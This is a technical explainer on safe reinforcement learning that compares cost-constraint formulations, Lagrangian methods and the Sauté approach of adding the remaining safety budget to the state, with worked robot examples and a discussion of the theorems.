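# Making the remaining safety budget part of the state in reinforcement learning

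## Cost limits in reinforcement learning and the usual way to enforce them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In many tasks, whoever runs the system also wants to limit the total of something harmful or scarce, such as wear on a robot arm, fuel burned by a drone, or time a car spends too close to cyclists. Most methods limit the average total over many runs. Newer methods aim to keep every run within the limit by letting the agent observe how much of its allowance is left and changing its reward once the allowance is gone. The best-known of these methods is *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022).

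### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, and receives a reward r(s, a). The world then moves to a new state s′ with a transition probability that depends only on s and a. A policy π is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes, and the rule may involve chance. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. The value function V(s) of a policy is the average discounted sum of rewards it collects starting from s. An episode is one run from start to finish.

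Take a warehouse robot at a junction, with a reward of 10 for reaching the loading dock. A short corridor with a wet floor gets it there in one step with probability 0.8; otherwise the robot slips and ends up back at the junction. A dry detour always works but takes two steps. With γ = 0.9 the detour is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The value v of trying the wet corridor until it works must satisfy

v = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × v,

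which gives v = 8 / 0.82, or about 9.76. The wet corridor is the better choice, slips and all.

The equation for v is a small case of the Bellman equation, which the value function of the best policy satisfies at every state:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

Here E is the average over the possible next states, and r(s, a) is the average reward of the step. Sootla and colleagues point to two consequences that reinforcement-learning algorithms rely on. First, under mild assumptions, the best action depends only on the present state, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it got there. Second, an algorithm can estimate long-run reward from samples by comparing the value of one state with the value of the next.

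### Adding a limit

Now suppose that each slip does 10 units of damage. A constrained Markov decision process adds to the ordinary one a cost c(s, a), never negative here, with its own discount factor γ_c, and a limit d that Sootla and colleagues call the safety budget. Write C for the total cost of one episode, the sum of γ_cᵗ · c(s, a) over its steps. The standard problem is then:

maximise J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(s, a)] subject to J_c(π) = E[C] ≤ d

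The limit applies to average cost. With costs undiscounted, a robot that always tries the wet corridor slips 0.25 times per episode on average, so its mean damage is 2.5. If d = 25, this is well within the limit. Yet in 8 episodes out of 1,000 the robot slips three times or more and takes at least 30 units of damage. Whether it stays within the budget therefore depends on whether "budget" refers to the average damage or to the damage in each episode.

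### Four readings of "stay within the budget"

In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) identify seven common ways to write a safety constraint, some of which apply to single steps or forbidden states. Four interpretations matter for a limit on an episode's total cost.

The first is the expected-cost constraint just given, E[C] ≤ d. It is still the common choice, as Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

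A chance constraint allows the total cost C to exceed the limit d with at most a small probability δ that the designer picks, written P(C > d) ≤ δ. Mestres and colleagues note that this is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost, although a suitable cost function can make the expected-cost limit imply the chance constraint. The survey by Wachi and colleagues contains the inequality behind one such implication. If each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, the expected cost is the expected number of unsafe steps. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state cannot exceed that number, so limiting the expected cost to δ also limits the probability to δ. The converse does not hold. An agent that spends 100 steps in unsafe states in one episode out of 100, and none in the rest, has a probability of 0.01 but an expected cost of 1, which is 100 times larger.

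A chance constraint also takes no account of how bad the rare failures are. With δ = 0.05 and d = 25, a policy that costs 26 in one episode out of 20 passes, and so does a policy that costs 1,000 in one episode out of 20, if both cost nothing otherwise. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) repairs this by averaging over the worst cases. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use the definition

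CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) }

and require it to stay below the limit. The quantity is the mean of the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, so α = 0.9 means the worst tenth. (The prose of the paper says "α-fraction", but the formula averages the worst 1 − α.) At α = 0 it is the plain average, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the worst case.

The almost-sure constraint requires P(C ≤ d) = 1. Sootla and colleagues motivate it with the example of aircraft, where a 0.99 probability of landing safely may not be good enough. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a version in which damage comes in whole units and no trajectory may contain more than a fixed number of them.

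Two policies illustrate how much the readings differ when d = 25. Policy A incurs a cost of exactly 25 in every episode. Policy B incurs a cost of 0 in half of its episodes and 50 in the other half.

| Reading | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| On average: E[C] ≤ 25 | 25, passes | 25, passes |
| With a chosen probability: P(C > 25) ≤ 0.05 | 0, passes | 0.5, fails |
| Over the worst tenth: CVaR at α = 0.9 ≤ 25 | 25, passes | 50, fails |
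| Almost surely: P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | 1, passes | 0.5, fails |

Policy B fails the CVaR test for every α above zero because excluding any of its zero-cost episodes raises the average cost above 25. The expected-cost constraint alone does not distinguish the two policies.

Sensible training can produce B. Suppose the agent makes one choice per episode, between a risky route with reward 10 and cost 50 and a free route with reward 4 and cost 0. Under an average limit of 25, it can take the risky route at most half the time, so the best policy is B, which chooses between the routes with equal probability and earns 7 on average. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the optimal policy of a constrained Markov decision process is, in general, random, whereas an unconstrained process always has a deterministic optimal policy. An almost-sure limit would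 allow only the free route, with a reward of 4. The stricter reading can therefore reduce reward considerably, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of an episode with cost 50.

### The Lagrangian method

Limiting the average cost is appealing partly because it simplifies the algebra. Wachi and colleagues observe that when reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of a weighted sum of the two is the weighted sum of their values. So for any fixed weight λ, an ordinary algorithm can train on the single reward r − λc without handling the constraint separately.

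λ is hard to choose. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried fixed values of λ on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. With λ = 1 the robot pursued reward and incurred very high costs, while with λ = 5 it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

The Lagrangian method lets the weight adjust itself. It starts from the function

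L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)

and looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible while λ, the multiplier, makes it as small as possible, subject to λ ≥ 0. This recovers the constraint. If a policy overspends on average, the bracket is positive and a growing λ drags L down without limit, so no such policy can win. If a policy underspends, the bracket is negative, the smallest L comes from λ = 0, and only the reward remains.

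Taken literally, that rule makes the multiplier a switch. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that for a fixed policy the exact best multiplier jumps from zero to its maximum allowed value as the mean cost crosses d, and they replace the jump with a smooth response. The ordinary method moves in small steps instead. The agent runs some episodes under the current policy, and the algorithm averages their costs to estimate J_c. The multiplier then moves by

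λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_c(π) − d)),

where η is a small step size. Next the policy takes a few learning steps on the reward r − λc, and the loop begins again. With d = 25, η = 0.01 and a mean cost of 45, each round adds 0.2 to λ.

These dynamics tend to overshoot. Suppose λ must reach 2 before the agent stops its high-cost behavior, and that training starts from λ = 0 with a mean cost of 45. λ then needs at least ten rounds to get there, and the policy exceeds the budget in the meantime. λ keeps rising while the mean cost is above the budget of 25, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to 25. The penalty is now too heavy, and the policy becomes more cautious than it needs to be. λ starts to fall only when the cost is below 25, and it is at its lowest when the cost climbs back through 25.

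In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) identify this as what control engineers call integral control, because λ is a running sum of past errors, apart from the floor at zero. The multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. They also point out that convergence proofs for the method have relied on λ changing more slowly than the policy, so many policies may break the limit during training.

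Those proofs also guarantee less than they seem to. According to Lu and colleagues, the guarantees typically hold for a mixture of all the policies produced during training, which means storing every policy and drawing one at random to deploy. If training alternates between policies that cost 0 and policies that cost 50, the mixture meets a limit of 25 on average, but there is a one-in-two chance of deploying a policy that costs twice the limit. In that case, the algorithm has effectively produced policy B. By adding regularising terms to the objective, Lu and colleagues prove guarantees for the final policy alone, but these still cover only its expected cost.

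Another difficulty is that each change of λ changes the reward r − λc, and therefore the values the algorithm is trying to learn. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, identify this as an obstacle to proving good rates for such methods, at least in tasks that never end.

### Two refinements

PID-Lagrangian, proposed by Stooke and colleagues, keeps the objective and changes only the rule for updating the multiplier. It adds two terms to the running sum. One is proportional to the cost's current excess over the limit and damps the swings. The other responds when the cost is rising, so it can act before the cost exceeds the limit. The method has three gains to set instead of one. Stooke and colleagues found it more robust to its settings than the plain version, but the tests in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC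 Lagrangian Methods* (2026) showed high sensitivity to the gain on the rising-cost term.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), from Achiam and colleagues, does not carry a multiplier over from one round to the next. At each update, it chooses the policy with the best estimated reward among those that are close to the current one and have an estimated mean cost within d. If there is none, it takes a recovery step aimed only at lowering the cost. A theorem bounds how far a single update can overshoot the limit, but the bound contains the factor 1 / (1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so it is too loose to guarantee much in long tasks.

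Both refinements make training steadier, but they still constrain the mean, so they don't distinguish policy A from policy B. The stricter reading could be written as a constraint for the Lagrangian method by assigning a cost of 1 to every episode that exceeds the budget and setting the limit on the average to zero. An average of zero would mean that episodes stay within the budget with probability one. But the multiplier could never decrease, because the frequency of exceeding the budget is never below zero. Chow and colleagues, who extended the Lagrangian method to chance constraints and CVaR, assume that some policy stays strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero.

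Can an ordinary algorithm, one that receives a reward and no separate constraint, learn to keep every episode within its budget?

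## Why the agent must know how much budget is left

An agent that observes only the ordinary state cannot adapt its behavior to how much of its safety budget is left. For example, two warehouse robots might reach the same junction, each having started with a budget of 25 units of damage. One has not slipped yet and can risk the wet corridor. The other has slipped twice and has 5 units left, so it must take the dry detour, because a third slip would bring its damage to 30. Both are in the state "junction" and differ only in their remaining budget, z, so a policy that depends only on the state has to treat them alike.

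### How the remaining budget changes from step to step

z starts at d. Without discounting, each step subtracts the cost just incurred, so z′ = z − c, where the prime marks the value at the next step.

Discounting complicates the bookkeeping. A cost c_t at step t adds only γ_cᵗ · c_t to the total, so the part of the budget left before step t is

w_t = d − (c_0 + γ_c · c_1 + … + γ_cᵗ⁻¹ · c_{t−1}).

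The next update subtracts γ_cᵗ · c_t, which requires the step number t as well as the cost. In the Sauté paper, Sootla and colleagues get rid of t by rescaling. They define z_t = w_t / γ_cᵗ, and then

z_{t+1} = (w_t − γ_cᵗ · c_t) / γ_cᵗ⁺¹ = (z_t − c_t) / γ_c,

or, without the time index, z′ = (z − c) / γ_c. With γ_c = 1 this is plain subtraction again.

The rescaled z is the discounted cost the agent may still incur, with discounting restarted at the current step. It can rise after a cost-free step, because all later costs are then discounted by one more step. With d = 25, γ_c = 0.9 and costs of 10, 0 and 10, z goes from 25 down to 16.7, up to 18.5 and down to 9.5. Over long episodes z can grow very large. At γ_c = 0.99, an untouched budget of 25 reaches about 580,000 after 1,000 steps. Such large numbers make poor inputs for a neural network, but if no step costs more than c_max, an implementation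 can cap z at c_max / (1 − γ_c) without losing anything. The discounted sum of all future costs is at most that figure, so once z reaches it, the agent cannot exceed the budget.

The update uses only the current z and the current cost. Earlier costs matter only through z, so the pair (s, z) can serve as the state of a Markov decision process.

Costs are never negative, so once the running total passes d, it stays above d. An episode therefore ends within its budget exactly when z stays at or above zero at every step. A negative cost could break this equivalence. With d = 25 and no discounting, costs of 30 and then −10 end at a permissible 20, although z dropped to −5 after the first step. Sootla and colleagues admit that replacing one constraint with infinitely many looks counterintuitive. They do it because a condition on each step can be built into that step's reward, which later lets them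 remove the constraint.

### Left or right

Castellano and colleagues prove with a very small example that policies based on the ordinary state cannot, in general, solve the almost-sure problem. The agent starts in the only state where it has a choice. Going left earns some reward, does one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same state. Going right ends the episode. Suppose each move left earns 1 and the budget is 3.

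An agent that observes its remaining budget z can follow the rule "left while z is at least 1, then right". Its budget goes from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0, and it earns 3 in every episode.

An agent that does not observe z sees the same situation each time, so it can only choose left with some fixed probability p. It overspends if it goes left four times or more, which happens with probability p⁴. This probability is zero only when p is zero, so the only policy that satisfies the almost-sure limit is "always right", which earns nothing.

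| Policy | Average reward | Average damage | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Left with probability 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 6% |
| Left with probability 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 32% |
| Left while z ≥ 1, then right | 3 | 3 | 0% |

The agent moves left p / (1 − p) times on average, which is 3 times at p = 0.75. Under an expected-cost constraint, this policy is as good as the one that observes z, since both earn 3 and do 3 units of damage on average. But in a quarter of episodes it goes right immediately and earns nothing. It exceeds the budget in about 32% of episodes and does at least ten units of damage in about 6%.

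A step counter would also solve this example, because the agent could go left three times and then stop. That works only because every move left does damage. Suppose instead that each move left does damage with probability one half. An agent with a counter but no record of its damage must still stop after three moves, since four moves could do four units of damage. An agent that observes z can continue until it has taken three units of damage, which takes six moves on average, so it earns twice as much on average under the same guarantee.

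### State and remaining budget together are enough

Castellano and colleagues prove in two steps that an optimal policy needs no further information about the past, such as the order in which the damage occurred.

Adding the remaining safety budget z to the original state s gives an enlarged process whose state is the pair (s, z). The enlarged process gives a policy with full memory no new information, because z can be calculated by subtraction from the history of the episode. Every full-memory policy in one process therefore has a counterpart in the other with the same expected reward, and a policy respects the safety limit if and only if its counterpart does.

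They then define a signal that equals 1 when a step takes z below zero and 0 otherwise. Limiting the expected total of this signal to zero is equivalent to the almost-sure constraint, as it was with a cost of 1 for every overspent episode. Under an expected-cost constraint, a policy that uses only the current state, now (s, z), can do as well as one that remembers the full history.

The result assumes finitely many states and actions, damage that comes in whole units, and episodes that eventually end under any policy. The left/right example violates the last assumption, because an agent that always goes left never finishes. Giving each move left a small chance of ending the episode fixes this. Four left moves in a row are still possible for any p above zero, so "always right" is still the only safe policy without z.

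In the warehouse, observing z lets the robot achieve a higher value under an almost-sure limit of 25. A policy that depends only on the junction and sometimes takes the wet corridor can slip three times, which would exceed the limit, so a robot that does not observe z must always take the detour, for a value of 9. A robot that observes z can use the corridor until it has slipped twice. Its value is 9 after two slips, 8 + 0.18 × 9 = 9.62 after one, and 8 + 0.18 × 9.62 ≈ 9.73 at the start. With no limit, the value was 9.76, so the strict guarantee lowers the value by 0.03 for a robot that observes z and by 0.76 for one that does not.

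### Does an average limit need it too?

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the Simmer method, argues that z is often crucial under an average limit as well. In its example, a robot must cross a hazard region to reach its goal and incurs a cost for each unit of time it spends inside. Two paths, one green and one blue, stay within the budget and cross at one point. A robot that arrives at the crossing on the green path and leaves on the blue one breaks the limit, so the paper argues that the robot needs to know at that point which path it arrived on.

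The drawing has no numbers, so suppose the safety budget is 20, the green path uses 15 of it before the crossing and 5 after, and the blue path uses 5 before and 15 after. Each path uses 20 in total, but switching from green to blue at the crossing would use 30.

A robot that can choose its path from the start needs no memory. It can follow green both before and after the crossing, a rule that depends only on position and always uses 20 units of budget. Memory matters when chance decides how the robot reaches the crossing, for instance because it starts in a random place. Suppose it arrives on each path half the time, with 5 units left if it came on green and 15 if it came on blue. A robot that observes z can stay on its path and always use exactly 20. Under an almost-sure limit, a robot that doesn't observe z must always leave on green, so it loses any extra reward that the blue exit offers.

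Under an average limit, however, the robot without z can toss a fair coin at the crossing. Its cost is then 20, 30, 10 or 20 with equal probability, which averages 20. It uses each exit as often as the robot with z does, so it collects the same reward on average. A quarter of its episodes cost 30, but an average limit permits that. (Memory would matter again if the average had to stay within 20 separately for each way of arriving.)

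The coin toss is an example of a general construction. Any policy, however much of the past it uses, can be replaced by one that depends only on the current state s and step t. The new policy chooses actions at random, with the same frequencies as the original policy when it is in s at step t. At each step, the two policies then visit each state and take each action there equally often. Expected reward and expected cost are sums over these frequencies, so both stay the same. The chance of overspending can change because it depends on which states and actions occur together in one episode, and the new policy does not preserve that.

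Often the policy can ignore the step number too. Older theory had already shown that a policy based on the ordinary state can be optimal under an expected-cost constraint in the standard case, although the Sauté paper calls this unclear. Castellano and colleagues cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* for the result that such policies suffice when the constraint is on the expected value of a sum. *Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* (1994) proves this for discounted problems with countably many states and actions. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that, with M constraints, an optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. With a single budget, it needs to randomise between two actions in at most one state, as in the left/right example with p = 0.75. *Expected total cost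 criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* shows that policies based on the ordinary state also suffice for undiscounted totals, even when costs can be negative.

The standard discounted result needs reward and cost to share a discount factor, but both the Sauté and the Simmer papers allow them to differ. For example, suppose an agent has one state and two actions, "work", which earns 1 and costs 1, and "rest", which earns and costs nothing. Let γ = 0.9, γ_c = 0.5 and the budget d = 1. If the agent sees only its state, it can work half the time, for a reward of 5. A better plan is to rest once and then work forever, which gives a reward of 9 at a discounted cost of 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, just within the budget. An agent that sees the remaining budget z can follow this plan, because z starts at 1, becomes 2 after the rest, and stays at 2. However, z only tracks time here, so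 a step counter would work as well. Fixed-length episodes, which the Simmer paper uses, can also make the best action depend on the time left.

So the Simmer claim is too strong as a statement about what an optimal policy requires. The paper supports it partly with results from deterministic control, where the average cost and the actual cost are equal. Those results apply to limits that every run must satisfy, and don't settle whether an optimal policy needs z when the limit is on the average cost over random episodes.

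The paper also has some evidence that z helps an algorithm learn. With three random seeds on a simulated pendulum, a Lagrangian method had trouble converging without z, while the same method with z kept its mean cost within the limit almost throughout. Sootla and colleagues suggest that z helps when costs are sparse, because it constantly shows the agent how close it is to a violation. This is plausible but can't be the full explanation. For a fixed multiplier, the future sum of r − λc from a given state does not depend on what the agent has already spent, so z adds nothing to the value that the algorithm is trying to estimate. In episodes of fixed length, z may help partly by indicating roughly how much time has passed. A comparison with an agent that observes the step number instead of z would test this.

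### Where the idea came from

Both papers by Sootla and colleagues trace the idea to control engineering, specifically to *Nonlinear Control Synthesis Under Double Constraints* (Daryin and Kurzhanski, 2005). Daryin and Kurzhanski study how to steer a system to a target despite bounded disturbances, with both a quadratic bound and a hard bound on the controls. An earlier paper, *Nonlinear Control Synthesis under Two Types of Constraints*, uses dynamic programming to solve the problem for a similar pair of limits, one of them on an integral over the whole run. Under an integral limit, as with a tank of fuel, what the controller can still do depends on how much is left. The two control papers deal with known systems, so nothing has to be learned by trial and error.

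A second line of work came from the study of risk. In *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011), Bäuerle and Ott looked for policies that minimise the average-value-at-risk (another name for CVaR) of total discounted cost. They reduced the problem to an ordinary Markov decision process with an extended state. This works because, for a fixed threshold ν, the only part of the CVaR formula that depends on the policy is the expected excess of the total cost over ν. To keep that excess small, the agent has to know how much of ν is left after its past costs, which is the remaining budget with ν in place of d. The method searches for the best ν rather than taking it as an imposed limit, and exceeding ν is undesirable but not forbidden.

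Damage budgets reached reinforcement learning in stages. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) allowed no damage and ended the episode at the first unit of it. With a budget of zero, z stays at zero until the agent fails, so the ordinary state is enough. The original May 2021 version of *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) also allowed no damage. A later revision includes a safety budget, but it cites the group's December 2021 paper, the one with the left/right example, for the proof that the enlarged process is equivalent. The budget should therefore be dated to December 2021 rather than May.

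The Simmer paper credits Sauté with introducing this form of safety state to reinforcement learning. That seems fair for discounted costs of any size, but Castellano and colleagues already had the undiscounted version for damage counted in whole units. They also kept the limit as an explicit constraint on the enlarged process, whereas Sauté moves it into the reward.

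## Replacing the constraint with a changed reward

An algorithm that receives only a reward can't enforce a separate constraint, even if it observes z. In the Sauté paper, Sootla and colleagues therefore change the reward so that an agent that only maximises reward has a reason to stay within its budget.

### The decision process

The Sauté process has the augmented state (s, z). The ordinary state moves with its usual probabilities, while z starts at d and follows the update from the previous section, z′ = (z − c(s, a)) / γ_c. The agent receives the reshaped reward

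r̃(s, z, a) = r(s, a) if z ≥ 0, and −∞ if z < 0,

and its task is to maximise E[Σ γᵗ r̃]. Once z has fallen below zero it stays there, and discounting gives no relief, since any positive multiple of −∞ is still −∞.

A learning algorithm can't average infinite rewards, so Sootla and colleagues use a finite penalty n in practice:

r̃_n(s, z, a) = r(s, a) if z ≥ 0, and −n if z < 0.

In a task that never ends, an agent that has exceeded its safety budget receives −n at every later step whatever it does, so every state with z < 0 has the value −n / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and the penalty n = 200 used in most of the paper's double-pendulum experiments, this value is −20,000.

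The penalty −n has to be lower than any ordinary reward. If a robot received −1 per step until it reached its goal, but 0 per step once it had exceeded its safety budget, it would do best to exceed the budget as fast as possible.

### A wrapper around the environment

In code, the change fits into a wrapper, a thin layer between the environment and the learning algorithm:

```
reset():
    s = env.reset()
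    z = 1
    return (s, z)

step(a):
    s, r, c, done = env.step(a)
    z = (z - c / d) / γ_c
    if z < 0:
        r = -n
    return (s, z), r, done
```

The wrapper divides z by d, so z starts at 1 for every budget, which gives the neural network an input of a convenient size. With γ_c = 1, the value Sootla and colleagues use in all their Sauté experiments, z stays between 0 and 1 until the agent overspends. With a smaller γ_c, z can rise above 1 after cost-free steps. Their remark that the normalized z always lies between 0 and 1 is therefore not true in general.

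Most reinforcement-learning algorithms interact with the environment only by calling `reset` and `step`. The wrapped environment gives them one more number in each observation and a single reward, so they can run on it unchanged. They don't have to learn a multiplier or a second value function for the cost, as Lagrangian versions of many algorithms do. The wrapper adds only one setting, the penalty n, and needs only the cost of the step just taken, not a formula for the cost. Sootla and colleagues ran it with three algorithms that learn directly from experience (PPO, TRPO and SAC) and two that also learn a model of the environment (MBPO and PETS).

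Small details of the code can change the problem. OmniSafe (2023), a library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, keeps the original reward only while z > 0, so an agent that uses exactly its whole budget receives the penalty. OmniSafe also converts the budget when γ_c is below 1. It multiplies d by (1 − γ_cᵀ) / ((1 − γ_c) · T), where T is the maximum length of an episode, which is the discounted total of a budget spent evenly over T steps. For d = 25, T = 1,000 and γ_c = 0.99, the converted budget is 2.5. An episode with no cost for 400 steps and a cost of 1 at each of the remaining 600 has a discounted total of about 1.8, so it passes, although its plain total is 600. Anyone who cares about the plain total should keep γ_c at or very near 1. (At exactly 1, OmniSafe's formula divides by zero.)

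### Theorem 1: environments without chance

The paper's first theorem covers environments in which every action has only one possible outcome. In these environments, the constrained problem, its Lagrangian form and the reshaped problem with the infinite penalty all have the same optimal policies.

The proof compares a policy's score under each problem. If the policy stays within budget, z never falls below zero, and the reshaped rewards add up to the ordinary total J_r. If it exceeds the budget, its running cost passes d after finitely many steps, so z falls below zero and the total is −∞. The Lagrangian form gives the same scores, because minimising over λ leaves J_r for a policy within budget and −∞ for one that exceeds it. Maximising the score therefore means maximising J_r over the policies that stay within budget, if there are any.

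The Lagrangian form and the reshaped problem no longer agree when outcomes are random. The Lagrangian form constrains only the average cost, so policy B from the first section satisfies a budget of 25. The reshaped problem gives policy B a value of −∞ because half of its episodes exceed the budget.

### Theorem 2: random outcomes and a finite penalty

The second theorem allows random outcomes and has two parts. For any finite n, the Bellman equation holds on the augmented state,

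V_n(s, z) = max over a of { r̃_n(s, z, a) + γ · E[V_n(s′, z′)] },

and some optimal policy depends only on (s, z). As n grows, the optimal values V_n fall steadily towards V_∞, the optimal value under the infinite penalty.

Sootla and colleagues make three assumptions, given here for rewards instead of task costs:

- The reshaped reward is bounded, never positive and upper semicontinuous, which means that wherever it jumps, it takes the higher value at the jump itself.
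- The set of actions is compact (for actions described by a list of numbers, closed and bounded).
- The transitions are weakly continuous. A small change in s, z or a makes only a small change in the average of any bounded continuous function of the next augmented state.

The sign condition does not restrict the method in an endless task, because subtracting a constant from every reward, including the penalty, lowers all values by the same amount. Upper semicontinuity matters more. Suppose an agent with a budget of 1 chooses a cost x between 0 and 1 and earns x. Under the rule z ≥ 0, it should choose x = 1. Under OmniSafe's rule, z > 0, choosing x = 1 triggers the penalty, and any x below 1 is worse than one closer to 1, so no best action exists.

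The third assumption excludes a very common kind of cost, although Sootla and colleagues call their assumptions mild. Since z′ depends on c(s, a), the cost has to be continuous too. A cost of 1 for each step inside a hazard zone jumps at the zone's edge, so two almost identical positions can lead to values of z′ a whole unit apart. They note that Gaussian transitions with a continuous mean and variance satisfy the assumption. The Gaussian noise smooths the next position, but the update of z has no noise. Discrete states and actions avoid this problem, because every function on a discrete set is continuous. *Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), which restates the theorems for reward maximisation, uses this fact for text made of tokens.

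The first part of the theorem follows from a standard argument. If two guesses at the value function differ by at most m in any state, putting each into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives results that differ by at most γm. Repeating this shrinks the difference towards zero, so only one bounded function can satisfy the equation, and that function is V_n. The assumptions ensure that in every state, some action attains the maximum. An agent that always takes such an action is optimal, and it needs only s and z to choose it.

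For the second part, the paper relies on a theorem by Hernandez-Lerma and Munoz de Ozak (1992), in *Discrete-Time Markov Control Processes with Discounted Unbounded Costs*. Raising n can only lower the values, and V_n never drops below V_∞, so the values have a limit that is at least V_∞. Compactness allows the limit and the maximum over actions to be swapped, so the limit satisfies the Bellman equation with the infinite penalty. Some policy picks a maximising action in that equation at every state. Because no reward is positive, applying the equation repeatedly under this policy shows that the policy earns at least the limit. No policy can earn more than V_∞, so the limit is also at most V_∞, and the two are equal.

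The Sauté paper's application of this theorem has a flaw. Hernandez-Lerma and Munoz de Ozak assume that from every state, some policy has a finite expected cost. Sootla and colleagues say this follows from bounded costs, which is true for each finite n. But in the limit process, the assumption fails in every state with z < 0, because every policy there has value −∞. The flaw looks repairable. With no positive rewards, the proof never has to subtract one infinity from another, and its steps seem to hold if −∞ is allowed as a value.

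The same repair would settle another question that the paper leaves open. Sootla and colleagues say that they can't generally claim the Bellman equation for the infinite penalty without further assumptions. *On the Convergence of Optimal Actions for Markov Decision Processes* (2015) suggests that the equation holds quite generally for discounted problems, and that the additional conditions serve to guarantee an optimal policy. But a Bellman equation with infinite values would be of little help to a learning algorithm. In an overspent state every action has value −∞, so the algorithm can't rank them. The argument that updates shrink the difference between value estimates also fails, because the difference between two infinite values is undefined. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise describes almost-sure constraints as a problem for dynamic programming, and probably for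 deep reinforcement learning as well.

### Theorem 3: almost-sure safety

The third theorem applies only to the infinite penalty. If an optimal policy under that penalty has a finite value, it is also optimal for the almost-sure problem, in which the agent maximises ordinary reward subject to z ≥ 0 at every step with probability one.

The theorem holds because a policy that overspends with any positive probability has an expected total of −∞, so a policy with a finite value overspends with probability zero. The reshaped and ordinary rewards are equal for policies that never overspend, so the optimal policy of the reshaped problem is the best of the safe ones. If every policy sometimes overspends, no policy has a finite value and the theorem doesn't apply.

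In a conference talk, Sootla and colleagues summed up the theory as a guarantee of almost-sure safety. That guarantee applies only to the problem with infinite n. Agents are trained with a finite n, and the paper doesn't prove that the optimal policy is almost surely safe in that case. It also doesn't prove that the optimal policies converge as n grows, and it states that they need not. The values V_n do converge, but a policy can have nearly the right value and still occasionally exceed the safety budget. The published version says that a large n should approximate the safe policy well in many practical cases, though there may be exceptions.

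Even when the policies do converge, each of them can be unsafe. Suppose a robot chooses a speed x between 0 and 1, gains a reward of x, and overspends with probability x². If the total penalty for overspending is K, the robot maximises x − Kx², and its best speed is 1 / (2K). As K grows, this speed approaches zero, the only safe choice, but never reaches it. At K = 20,000 the robot overspends about once in 1.6 billion episodes, which is a very small probability but not zero.

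In problems with finitely many states, actions and values of z, a large enough penalty works exactly, provided that a safe policy exists. There are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare, and each unsafe one has a positive probability of overspending, so a large enough n makes all of them worse than the safe policy. When the warehouse robot has 5 units of budget left, the wet corridor earns 10 with probability 0.8; otherwise the robot slips, overspends the budget and loses all chance of reward. The corridor is worth at most 8 and the dry detour 9, so the robot avoids the corridor even with n = 0. In a larger problem, the necessary n depends on the probability of the rarest accident that a policy could risk for more reward, which the designer usually doesn't know.

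### A shortcut worth the risk

With γ = 0.99 and n = 200 again, overspending lowers the discounted reward by about 20,000. Suppose a shortcut gives 3 more reward than the safe route but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of overspending. Its expected penalty is 20,000 / 10,000 = 2, which is less than the gain, so the optimal agent takes the shortcut every time and overspends in about 100 of every million episodes. Under the infinite penalty, it would never take the shortcut, however large the gain.

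In general, the agent accepts a gain g at a probability p of overspending whenever

g > p · n / (1 − γ).

Raising n above 300 removes the incentive to take this shortcut. A shortcut that gains the same 3 with a 1 in a million chance of breaking the limit needs n above 30,000, and very large penalties can cause numerical trouble in training. With any finite penalty, the agent will still risk breaking the limit when the chance of doing so is small enough relative to the gain.

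This calculation assumes that the agent knows the probabilities. An agent that learns from samples may never encounter the accident. If it takes the shortcut in 10,000 training episodes, there is a 37% chance that it never overspends the budget. In that case it never receives the penalty, so even an infinite penalty cannot deter it.

### When the violation comes later

The gain often comes long before the agent exceeds its budget. A robot might use up its budget early to save time and have none left for a hazardous stretch near the end of the route. If the penalties start k steps after the gain, discounting multiplies them by γᵏ. For a gain of 3, the figures are as follows.

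| Steps until the penalties start | Discounted cost of overspending | Highest probability of overspending the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| 100 | 7,321 | 0.04% |
| 500 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 100% |

In the last row, the optimal agent takes the 3 even though it is certain to overspend.

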